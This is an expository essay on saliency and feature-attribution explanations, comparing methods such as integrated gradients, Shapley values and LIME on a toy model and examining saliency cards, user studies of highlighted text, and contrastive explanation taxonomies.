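# Taxonomies of saliency and feature-attribution explanations, and whether they match what users need

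## What saliency and feature-attribution explanations are, and how they are judged

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how much it contributed to that output. For images, the numbers are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. If a classifier labels a photograph "husky", the map may highlight the dog's muzzle. It may also highlight the snow, which would suggest that the classifier uses snow as a cue for the label.

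Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) write in *Saliency Cards* that machine-learning researchers use these explanations to examine new models and clinicians use them in decisions about patients. Dozens of methods produce them, and two methods often give different numbers for the same prediction. To choose between methods, people need to know what the numbers mean and how to tell a good explanation from a poor one.

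### How the main methods compute their scores

A very small model is enough to make the methods disagree. It takes three features and returns a score for some class A:

A = 2·x1 + max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where A = 2 + 1 = 3. Most methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For pictures this is often a black image; here it is (0, 0, 0), where A = 0. Feature x1 adds 2 on its own. Features x2 and x3 add 1 together, but neither adds anything without the other. The methods differ in how they share out that 1.

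The simplest family uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass through the network, and keep only its size. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would change the class score a lot. In the small model, x2 + x3 − 1 is above zero at the input, so the gradient is (2, 1, 1). Grad-CAM applies the idea at the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids that respond to things like object parts. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, average it into one weight per grid, add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. This gives a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for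 two of the networks in the paper, which is why Grad-CAM pictures look like soft blobs. Grad-CAM can't be applied to the small model, which has no convolutional layers.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, and that can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of a function with one feature, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only feature in the model gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves along the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

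score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂A(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1. In the small model the input at stage α is (α, α, α), and the second term is max(0, 2α − 1), which is 0 until α reaches 0.5 and then rises. The gradients for x2 and x3 are therefore 0 over the first half of the path and 1 over the second, an average of 0.5. The gradient for x1 is 2 throughout. The scores are (2, 0.5, 0.5), which add up to 3, the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

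The choice of baseline can change the attributions, even among baselines where the model scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is near zero, but (0, 1, 0) also scores zero in the small model, and with that baseline integrated gradients gives (2, 0, 1).

Occlusion needs no calculus: hide part of the input and watch the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the original test, in which a grey square covers one part of a photograph after another. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the face hidden but a ball still in view the network's top label became "tennis ball". Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a one-at-a-time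 version that sets a single feature to zero and records the drop. In the small model:

- without x1, A = 0 + 1 = 1, a drop of 2
- without x2, A = 2 + 0 = 2, a drop of 1
- without x3, A = 2 + 0 = 2, a drop of 1

That gives (2, 1, 1), which adds up to 4 because occlusion counts the shared 1 twice. Hiding x2 and x3 together lowers the score by only 1. The same effect appears in real images. Ancona and colleagues found that the heatmap changed with the size of the grey patch and concentrated on the main subject only when the patch was large. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) avoids committing to one patch by hiding thousands of random combinations of regions and scoring each pixel by the average output across the masks that left it visible.

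Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. Start from nothing and add the features one at a time, in every possible order; a feature's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that feature arrives. As a formula, with v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present and n for the number of features:

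φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S without i

Three features can be added in six orders. Adding x1 raises the score by 2 in all six. Adding x2 raises it by 1 in the three orders where x3 is already present and by 0 in the other three, so x2 gets 0.5, and so does x3. The result is (2, 0.5, 0.5), the same as with integrated gradients, but this agreement is partly a coincidence. For the function min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1 while Shapley values split it equally, and they concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that sum to the output, give nothing to missing features, and never fall for a feature whose contribution has grown. The theorem takes v(S) as given,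 but a real model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so somebody has to decide what to put in its place, and different decisions produce different Shapley variants.

The last family fits a simple model, called a surrogate, around a single prediction. The best-known version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels (or a text into words), greys out random patches, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and keeping only a few patches. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. On the small model, the coefficients depend on the weighting. If all eight on/off patterns count equally, the fit gives (2, 0.5, 0.5) plus a constant of −0.25, so the surrogate predicts 2.75 at the input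 where the model gives 3. As the weight shifts towards the patterns nearest (1, 1, 1), the scores for x2 and x3 rise towards 1. LIME's weighting is a heuristic, but Lundberg and Lee derived the weighting that reproduces Shapley values exactly.

| Method | Scores for x1, x2, x3 | Sum | Question the scores answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | How fast would the score move if this feature changed slightly from where it is? |
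| One-at-a-time occlusion | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | How much would the score fall if this feature alone were missing? |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | How much of the rise from the baseline belongs to this feature, if all features grow together? |
| Shapley values | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | How much does this feature add on average, over every order of arrival? |
| LIME | 2, and between 0.5 and 1 for x2 and x3 | varies | Which linear rule best imitates the model near this input? |

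None of these rows is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question. What a person wants to know can still determine which method to use. Ancona and colleagues model capital in ten years' time as C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. If the investor has put nothing into x2, its gradient is still 10 but its occlusion score is zero. An investor deciding where to put the next euro needs the gradient, while one who wants to know where the existing capital came from needs the occlusion score.

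### Scoring an explanation without asking anyone

Most evaluations try to establish faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Researchers can't observe this directly in a large network, so they test it indirectly. The deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues are the standard example. For deletion, researchers rank the features by attribution, remove them from the most important down, run the model after each removal, and plot the output against the share of features removed. If the top features mattered, the output drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from an emptied input and puts the features back in the same order, so a large area is good.

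The attributions (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.5) both rank x1 first and tie x2 with x3. If we take x2 before x3, deletion produces the outputs 3, 1, 0, 0, and the area under the straight lines joining them is 0.83. Insertion produces 0, 2, 2, 3, with an area of 1.83. Both tests give a worse score to a poor explanation that ranks x1 last. Its deletion outputs are 3, 2, 2, 0, which raises the area to 1.83, and its insertion outputs are 0, 0, 1, 3, which lowers the area to 0.83.

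Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the features' attributions. The two sets of numbers in the table differ by a factor of two on x2 and x3, but they get identical scores because the order is the same. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, showed this by rescaling a bird classifier's heatmap into several versions, some diffuse and some tightly focused. The versions got equal deletion and insertion scores, although a person would hardly take them for the same explanation.

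Removal tests also have to replace the removed pixels with something. Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion but start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, because a shape revealed on a blank canvas can itself suggest a label (an oval patch may be mistaken for a balloon). Blurring reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Gomez and colleagues found that by the time 40 per cent of the picture was masked, the bird classifier's internal representation of the altered images had moved well away from that of ordinary photographs. A score may then fall because the input is unlike anything the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this objection to removal tests in 2017.

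Localisation measures how much the highlighted area overlaps a region that people marked as the object or the evidence. The simplest version is the pointing game, in which an explanation counts as a hit if its most strongly highlighted point falls inside the marked region. These tests reward agreement with the annotator, who may be wrong about what the model relies on. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct explanation will highlight the road instead of the car.

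Minimality is how few features an explanation marks as important. Gomez and colleagues measure it by dividing the highest score by the mean, which gives 1.5 for the scores (2, 1, 1) and 2 for (2, 0.5, 0.5). But they also tell users to first rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, which turns both sets of scores into (1, 0, 0) and removes the difference.

Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input, the target label or the model changes. How much it should change depends on what happens to the output. The small model's gradient does poorly on this measure. Moving the input from (1, 0.51, 0.51) to (1, 0.49, 0.49) lowers the score only from 2.02 to 2, but changes the gradient from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 0).

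### Scoring an explanation with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels that most later work has kept. Application-grounded evaluation tests whether an explanation helps real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part and the experiment costs less. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues asked non-experts to use LIME to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a proxy metric, a computed score that stands in for usefulness. Deletion, insertion, minimality and sensitivity are in this group, as is localisation, because although people drew the boxes, nobody has to look at the explanation.

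Doshi-Velez and Kim consider evaluation by proxy, without human subjects, most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They allow exceptions for immature methods and for cases where experimenting on people would be unethical. Much of the field has skipped this validation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, observe that most work in computer science relies on computed scores, that user studies are comparatively rare, and that researchers tend to assume people will understand a more faithful explanation better. Petsiuk and colleagues had a good reason for leaving people out, since a person's opinion about which pixels matter is not evidence of what the network used. But that reason concerns only faithfulness, and even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to improve its reader's understanding.

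Studies with people can be further divided by whether they record what people say about an explanation or how they perform with it. Perceived usefulness is what people say, such as whether the explanation was clear, whether they trust it, or which of two they prefer. Measured usefulness is what people do better with the explanation than without it. This division does not follow the three levels, since a study with practising radiologists may collect only ratings while an online experiment with laypeople may count correct answers. The distinction matters because perceived and measured usefulness can differ. Baer and colleagues cite evidence that people's sense of having understood often exceeds what they can show on a test.

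The most common test of whether explanations help people understand a model is forward simulation. Participants see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers use the participants' accuracy as a measure of how well they understand the model. A fair test needs a comparison group without explanations, since people can often guess an image classifier's answer by recognising the object.

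The result also depends on which predictions the experimenter asks for. Suppose participants know that the small model scores 3 at (1, 1, 1) and treat attributions as amounts to subtract. When asked for the score without x2, those who saw (2, 1, 1) correctly answer 2, while those who saw (2, 0.5, 0.5) answer 2.5. When asked for the score without x2 and x3, the first group answers 1 and the second correctly answers 2. An experiment that asked only about removing x2 would therefore favor (2, 1, 1), while one that asked only about removing both features would favor (2, 0.5, 0.5).

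### Three ways to sort explanations

Researchers have tried to organise the many methods and measures in three ways, most commonly by how methods compute their scores. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large group of methods through three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to track, and how to summarise the effects. Sarpong and Commey propose five choices that also cover gradients and paths, including the baseline the input is compared with and the neighbourhood that counts as local. Such schemes are precise, and they reveal connections between methods that look different. For example, Ancona and colleagues proved that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, gives the same result as multiplying gradient by input in networks whose only non-linear step is max(0, z). But a method's family is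 a poor guide to the scores it will produce. In the small model, gradient and integrated gradients both use derivatives and disagree, while gradient agrees with occlusion, which uses no derivatives.

Other researchers classify methods by their properties. Boggust and colleagues describe each method by ten attributes, such as minimality and sensitivity to the label, and leave users to decide which matter for the task. A third approach starts from the question a person is asking. It distinguishes "why husky?" from "why husky rather than wolf?", and narrow categories such as husky from broad ones such as dog.

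Classifying explanations by property or by question assumes something about users, and researchers can test that assumption in two ways. Interviews and surveys can help show whether the categories match what people want, provided that the participants have a use for the explanations and the researchers did not supply the answers along with the categories. Researchers can also test whether measures built on the taxonomy predict how well people perform, which requires an experiment comparing the computed scores with people's results on forward simulation or another task. A taxonomy can pass one test and fail the other, because people may ask for a property that does not improve their accuracy, or do better with explanations they would not have chosen.

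## Saliency cards: ten attributes and nine interviews

A saliency card is a standard document about one saliency method, similar to the "model cards" that developers publish with machine-learning models. Boggust and colleagues presented the format at a conference in 2023 to give people better grounds for choosing a method than its popularity. Each card summarizes the algorithm, shows an example map, and then describes the method under ten attributes. Boggust and colleagues based the attributes on goals and tests that recurred in 25 papers introducing saliency methods and 33 evaluations of such methods, then tried them out on a broad set of methods. They call the attributes "user-centric", but they drew them from research papers and showed them to users only afterwards, in nine interviews.

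### The ten attributes

Five attributes come under the heading of methodology, which covers how a method works and what it needs.

A saliency method is deterministic if it always produces the same map for the same input, label and model. LIME alters the input at random and RISE draws random masks, so either can give a different map on each run. The radiologist among the interviewees worried that a single map might mislead, because a diagnosis can depend on a small area of an image, and that comparing several maps would take too long. One developer of saliency methods saw a use for the variation. An image may contain several separate groups of pixels that would each be enough for the network's answer, and repeated runs can reveal them, including groups unrelated to the object.

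Hyperparameter dependence is how much the map depends on settings the user has to choose. Plain gradients have no such settings, but integrated gradients depends on a baseline, which is usually black. A black pixel doesn't differ from that baseline, so it scores zero however much the model relies on it. Boggust and colleagues give the example of an X-ray in which a fracture appears black. Integrated gradients would mark the fracture as unimportant if a software vendor had left the baseline at its default.

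Model agnosticism describes whether a method can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Computational biologists often use proprietary models through a web page, where they upload data and get predictions back. They can't use Grad-CAM there, because it needs the network's internal activations and gradients.

Computational efficiency is how much computing it takes to produce a map. Boggust and colleagues timed eleven methods on a 224-by-224-pixel image, using one graphics processor. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM took on the order of a hundredth of a second, and LIME on the order of ten seconds. The difference hardly matters for a single image, but one researcher they interviewed computes maps for entire datasets. At those speeds, 100,000 images would take about 17 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than eleven days with LIME.

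Semantic directness is how simply the meaning of a method's scores can be explained. The SIS method returns a smallest set of pixels from which the model still gives the same answer with confidence, an idea most people can follow. To interpret LIME's scores, a reader must first understand what a surrogate model is. Nobody has devised a test for semantic directness, so the cards only describe what the scores mean.

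The next three attributes each cover one kind of sensitivity, because a method can respond well to one kind of change and badly to another. Input sensitivity means that the map reacts to input changes that alter the model's output and ignores those that don't. One interviewee, a fairness researcher, checks whether a model's decision changes when a person's sensitive attributes are inverted. If the decision changes but the map gives those attributes no weight, a discriminatory model can appear fair.

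Label sensitivity means that the map changes with the label being explained. The biologist in the interviews trains models that predict how well one antibody binds to several target molecules, then compares the maps for the different targets. If the method barely reacted to the label, the maps would suggest that the model treats the targets more similarly than it does. The biologist would be unlikely to notice the error, since nobody fully understands antibody binding. Model sensitivity means that the map changes when the model changes in a way that matters. One researcher compares maps from successive stages of training, which would be pointless if the method produced nearly the same map at every stage.

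The last two attributes, grouped as perceptibility, concern the person looking at the map. Minimality concerns how many unnecessary features the map marks. The biologist works with long chains of amino acids, and colleagues who read the maps can't sift through hundreds of highlighted positions. Other tasks in the field use chains of only nine amino acids, where a reader might prefer to see every position that had any influence. Perceptual correspondence is whether the signal a viewer perceives in the map matches the scores behind it. A method does badly if its maps contain visual artefacts that look like evidence.

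### What the nine participants wanted

Boggust and colleagues recruited four of the nine participants through their professional network and five through an open call in their organisations and on Twitter. Three were machine-learning researchers and three were developers of saliency methods. The others were a consultant, the computational biologist (who also develops saliency methods) and the radiologist, who had never used a saliency method. The interviews were video calls lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

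The eight participants with experience first described how they worked. All eight had chosen methods because earlier work used them, and two had also considered ease of implementation. The interviewers then explained the attributes with example images and asked how much each one mattered for the participant's task. They discussed only five attributes with the radiologist (determinism, hyperparameter dependence, semantic directness, minimality and perceptual correspondence), so the table rows for those five add up to nine and the other rows add up to eight.

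| Attribute | Essential | Nice to have | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Hyperparameter dependence | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Model agnosticism | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational efficiency | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Semantic directness | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Input sensitivity | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Label sensitivity | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Model sensitivity | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimality | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Perceptual correspondence | 3 | 3 | 3 |

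No interviewee called label sensitivity or hyperparameter dependence unimportant, and six of the eight asked about model sensitivity called it essential. Interviewees were evenly split on perceptual correspondence. Computational efficiency mattered a lot to the researcher who had whole datasets to process, but not at all to the biologist, who had plenty of computing power.

The interviewees disagreed about minimality, which method designers often treat as something every reader wants. The biologist called it essential. One developer preferred less minimal maps, fearing that a sparse map would show only the features the model needed for its answer and hide other cues it had picked up, some of them spurious. The radiologist was used to noise in medical images and didn't expect a clean map. In separate experiments in 2022 and 2025, researchers tested whether sparse maps help people understand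 a model.

The table puts the developer and the radiologist in the same cell, although one disliked minimality and the other merely didn't need it. It also lists the developer who hoped to exploit random variation among the people for whom determinism was nice to have. The counts therefore show how much people cared about an attribute, but only roughly whether they wanted more or less of it.

The interview findings also come from people who were sorting a list that somebody else had written. At the start of the interviews, participants often named faithfulness as the ideal, and the ten attributes helped them be more specific. One developer, for instance, decided that a good method had to be sensitive to the label and the model, but not necessarily to the input. The interviews are better evidence that the list helps people describe what they want precisely than that they would have come up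 with these ten attributes themselves, especially since four of the nine participants build saliency methods and only one is a clinician.

### Whether one method could suit everyone

Boggust and colleagues think a good saliency method doesn't have to pass every evaluation, although researchers often present their evaluations as "sanity checks" or "axioms", which implies that it should. A saliency map simplifies a model's behaviour, so it has to leave something out. A complete account would be something like a printout of all the model's weights, which would be no use to a reader. Which omissions are acceptable depends on what the reader wants to do. The interviews showed that readers want different things, and Boggust and colleagues conclude that probably no single method is ideal for every user and task.

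I don't think the table is enough to get there.

A single method can still suit users with different priorities. If the biologist needs a minimal map and the radiologist has no preference, one minimal map will do for both. A single method fails only if users want opposite things or want attributes that no method can combine.

Interviewees wanted opposite things in two cases. The biologist wanted few features marked, while the developer wanted all of them. The radiologist wanted the same map every time, while another developer hoped to learn from the differences between maps. Both conflicts may be partly solvable. Software could compute a full set of scores and let each reader choose how many to display. Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable, although this hides the variation without removing its cause.

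Boggust and colleagues report that none of the methods they surveyed was both model-agnostic and efficient, because model-agnostic methods usually have to run the model many times. They leave open whether a new method could be both. Their own timings make this division less clear, since RISE, which needs no access to the model's internals, took on the order of a tenth of a second, as did integrated gradients.

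The case for tailoring is weakest for label and model sensitivity. No participant asked for a map that stays the same when the label or model changes in a way that matters. A developer could agree with Boggust and colleagues about minimality and still require both sensitivities for most uses.

After sorting the attributes, participants took a few minutes to pick a method using example cards. Boggust and colleagues conclude that the cards help people select methods that suit their tasks. But they had no comparison group choosing without cards, and they didn't check how the chosen methods performed in participants' work. The interviews show what participants said they prioritized, but not whether choosing with cards helps people understand their models better.

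A card's usefulness also depends on the tests it reports. Boggust and colleagues sorted published results into pass, fail and inconclusive, and they admit that this can be subjective, because when one method outperforms another on a test, it isn't obvious whether the weaker one has failed. Researchers had also run many more tests on integrated gradients than on SIS, and participants found it hard to compare methods that had been evaluated with different tests.

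The biologist raised a more basic problem with the tests of model sensitivity. A standard one replaces the weights in a layer of the network with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. But the layer may be redundant. In that case the predictions stay the same, a good map should stay the same too, and the test counts this against the method. The biologist argued that with a black-box model it is almost impossible to guarantee that a change is meaningful. (This was also the one participant who rated model sensitivity unimportant.)

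Boggust and colleagues reply that researchers may invent better tests, or that model sensitivity may be too broad an attribute and should be split into narrower ones, such as sensitivity to layer randomisation. A narrower name would make the card more accurate, but readers still wouldn't know whether failing the test meant a method was flawed. Checking whether the randomisation altered the model's predictions would help more. The cards already include a related test, the implementation invariance of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires identical attributions for two networks that always give identical outputs. If randomising a layer left all the model's outputs unchanged, a method could fail the randomisation test because it gave the identical attributions that implementation invariance requires.

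### How people misread highlighted words

Perceptual correspondence had been tested far less than input or model sensitivity when Boggust and colleagues compiled their cards. The most direct test checks whether a feature's brightness in the map is proportional to its importance, and others check localisation, but neither kind involves asking viewers what they see.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with a shade of red behind each word. The workers learned that a deeper red meant the word had more influence on a model that judged whether the review was positive or negative. For each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important one particular word had been to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

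Schuff and colleagues deliberately chose the shades at random instead of taking them from a model. With a real model, long words might get higher scores because they matter more, and nobody could tell this apart from readers overrating long words. With random shades, any link between a word's length and its rating has to come from the reader or the display. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted each rating from the shade and nine other factors, allowing for people who give high ratings in general. If people read the colours exactly as intended, the other nine factors should have no effect.

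Five of them did have an effect:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again. A long word has a larger coloured box behind it.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings crept upwards over the course of the 150 sentences.
- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings than their shade warranted, presumably because participants mixed in their own view of what makes a review positive or negative.
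- A word's rank among the shades in its sentence mattered as well as the shade itself, so people were judging colours relative to each other.

The biases were small compared with the effect of colour shade. The F statistic, which indicates how clearly a factor's effect stands out from the noise, was 729 for the shade and between 1.6 and 4.4 for the five biases. The shade also moved the ratings over by far the widest range. Schuff and colleagues write that people "often mis-interpret the explanations", which sounds worse than these results, since most of the intended message got through. Biases of this size could plausibly change which of two similarly shaded words looks more important, but are unlikely to make a pale word look more important than a deep red one.

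Some of what the study counts as misreading may also be disbelief. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. They noticed the colour but didn't trust it, which is a reasonable response to a random explanation.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews. Word length biased the ratings in all three studies. The effect of sentence length, the effect of the shade's rank and the upward drift each appeared in two.

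The study with real scores also tested two remedies. One replaced the coloured boxes with a bar chart, which gives every word the same drawing area whatever its length. The effect of word length disappeared, which supports the idea that the coloured area had caused it. The other used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and adjusted the colours to compensate. It removed the upward drift but introduced a new distortion by word length. Neither remedy corrected most of the other biases.

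A year later, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of "New" changes how people read "York" when a map scores the two words separately. One hundred crowdworkers rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences; 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores. With random scores, a word's rating moved towards the colour of the word on its left when the two formed a phrase, and away from the colour of unrelated neighbours. Neighbours also affected ratings with SHAP scores, but the pattern differed, and the pull within phrases came from the word on the right.

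These effects were tiny too. In the experiment with random scores, the F statistic was 581 for the word's own shade and at most 1.5 for any neighbour effect. The word-length bias found earlier appeared again with both kinds of score, and it is the only bias that appeared in all five analyses across the two papers.

### Tests of highlighted text in 2025 and 2026

People who have to work with bars may not like them, although the bar chart looked like a simple fix in 2022. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts sort 1,000 research abstracts by type of study, with help from a language model. Depending on the condition, the display showed the model's attention weights as background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word, or didn't show them at all. These weights govern how much each word draws on the others inside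 the network, and researchers disagree about whether they explain a prediction.

For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. Bars also scored lowest for the other kinds of study, and the experts found them the most frustrating display. Average ratings for the highlights stayed at around 3 or below with every display, while the model's predicted probability was rated above 4. Carvallo and colleagues measured opinions of the displays, while Schuff and colleagues measured how accurately people read them, so both results can be right. Bars may be easier to read correctly but less pleasant to use. The two studies also used different bar designs, and only five experts gave ratings.

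Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, question whether highlighted words are the right kind of explanation, using fake product review detection as their example. Fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the words that sway a classifier may mean little to a shopper, who looks for things like personal detail and a coherent story. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, then used the answers to prompt a language model to write explanations in those terms. In a comparison with 166 participants, the written explanations received higher ratings than word highlights for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and decision support.

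All of these measure perceived usefulness. People will find an explanation convincing if it is built around cues they already believe in, whether or not the classifier used those cues. Naveed and colleagues themselves warn that free-form explanations can over-persuade.

Two other teams measured users' performance. Their highlights look like saliency maps, but the colours don't represent attribution scores, so the results show how people use highlighted text, not how well any attribution method works. In *HoT* (2025), by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, a language model tags the key facts in a question and marks where its answer uses them. The coloured tags cut the time people needed to check an answer from about 62 seconds to 47. They also made people better at recognising correct answers, but tended to make them believe wrong answers were right.

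In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents using language-model summaries, some of which contained planted errors. They could open the documents to check. Without highlights, they got 78.1 per cent of the questions right. Marking suspect sentences in one colour raised this to 84.4 per cent. Using separate colours for claims that contradicted the documents and claims that the documents didn't support raised it to 87.5 per cent, and adding a written explanation to each warning gave 86.9 per cent.

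The highlights helped less when they were wrong. In a follow-up with the same people, Kamei and colleagues flipped the warnings on half of the summaries. Accuracy was 78.6 per cent on those summaries and 90.0 per cent on the rest, but the two halves contained different questions, and this may explain part of the gap.

At the end of the main experiment, the participants ranked the four displays by usefulness. They tended to prefer displays with more information, and they ranked the version with written explanations highest. They were no more accurate with it than with the two-colour version, though with twelve people the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

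## A taxonomy by the user's question: contrast and granularity

A saliency card describes a method, regardless of what its reader wants to know about a particular prediction. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) start from the reader's question instead. Their scheme, Reference-Frame × Granularity (RFxG), sorts explanations along those two axes.

The reference frame is pointwise if the question names no alternative ("why husky?") and contrastive if it does ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Granularity is the breadth of the category, so "why husky?" is narrow and "why dog?" is broad. A question can also mix levels, as in "why husky and not some other dog?".

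Elisha and colleagues argue that a heatmap is ambiguous unless the viewer knows which question it answers. Fur texture may help a classifier tell a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, so a viewer who sees fur highlighted needs to know which comparison the map explains. The usual faithfulness tests, deletion and insertion, track the probability of only one class, so they can't show whether a map highlights what distinguishes that class from a similar one.

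### One method, several questions

An attribution method explains a number, which can be the score of a single class or a combination of class scores. Elisha and colleagues adapt existing methods by applying them to a difference or a sum of class scores.

| Question | What the method explains |
|---|---|
| Why sports car? | score of sports car |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | sports car − convertible |
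| Why sports car and not another car? | sports car − sum of the other cars |
| Why car? | sum of all the cars |
| Why car and not truck? | sum of the cars − sum of the trucks |

Adding a rival class, B = 2·x1, to the small model from the first section, A = 2·x1 + max(0, x2 + x3 − 1), shows what this changes. Both scores depend equally on x1, but only A's depends on x2 and x3. At the input (1, 1, 1), A scores 3 and B scores 2, so the model predicts A.

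The Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5) for A and (2, 0, 0) for B. For "why A rather than B?" the method explains A − B, which equals max(0, x2 + x3 − 1), and the values are (0, 0.5, 0.5). For the broad question "why A or B?" it explains A + B, and the values are (4, 0.5, 0.5). So x1 has the largest value for "why A?" and "why A or B?" but a value of zero for "why A rather than B?".

Someone who wants to know which feature's removal would erase A's lead needs the contrastive answer. Removing x2 leaves the two classes tied at 2, while A still leads by 1 to 0 after removing x1, even though x1 has by far the highest pointwise score.

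The contrastive values also equal A's values minus B's. This holds for Shapley values, gradients and integrated gradients, so for these methods a contrastive map adds no information to the two separate maps. But a person looking at two heatmaps would see x1 highlighted in both and would have to subtract the colours by eye.

*CASE* (2025) treats this kind of overlap as a failing. It proposes a test that compares a method's top-ranked features for different labels on the same image, and the method fails if they overlap too much. But in the small model, the correct maps for A and B have the same top feature, because x1 is the most important feature for both. Overlap can mean that a method ignores the label, which would be a serious fault, or that the two classes share their main evidence. We can't tell which from the test result without knowing what the model does.

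The contrastive version of Grad-CAM takes the gradient of A − B instead of A. It also has to skip Grad-CAM's last step, which sets negative values to zero, because a region that counts for B and against A is part of the answer to a contrastive question.

Adding up class scores can go wrong when the group is large. Suppose A has three rivals, each with a score of 2·x1. Explaining A minus the sum of the three gives (−4, 0.5, 0.5), which makes x1 look like strong evidence against A, although A relies on it exactly as much as each rival does. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already used a formula that avoids this. The formula treats a cluster of classes as one compound class, whose score is the logarithm of the sum of e^score over its members. The three rivals then have a joint score of 2·x1 + log 3, and the contrast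 with A is again (0, 0.5, 0.5). Plain addition is also fine for probabilities, since the sum is the probability of the group. But Elisha and colleagues' worked Grad-CAM example uses the raw scores, from before the network converts them to probabilities.

### Choosing the alternative

ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so every prediction can be contrasted with 999 alternatives, but most of these contrasts are uninformative. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed all 999 contrastive maps for a photograph that their network labelled "bull mastiff". Most of them highlighted the same region, the dog's face. The contrast with a boxer, a similar-looking breed, highlighted the snout.

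Elisha and colleagues always contrast the predicted class with the highest-scoring other class in its group. They take the groups from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns from general to specific, and require at least five classes in each. Their "car" group has ten, including sports car, convertible, cab, ambulance and Model T. If a group is too small, they merge it with its neighbours, and if the merged group has no single parent term, they label it by joining the old names. Users seem unlikely to ask "why this?" about a category created only to meet the five-class minimum.

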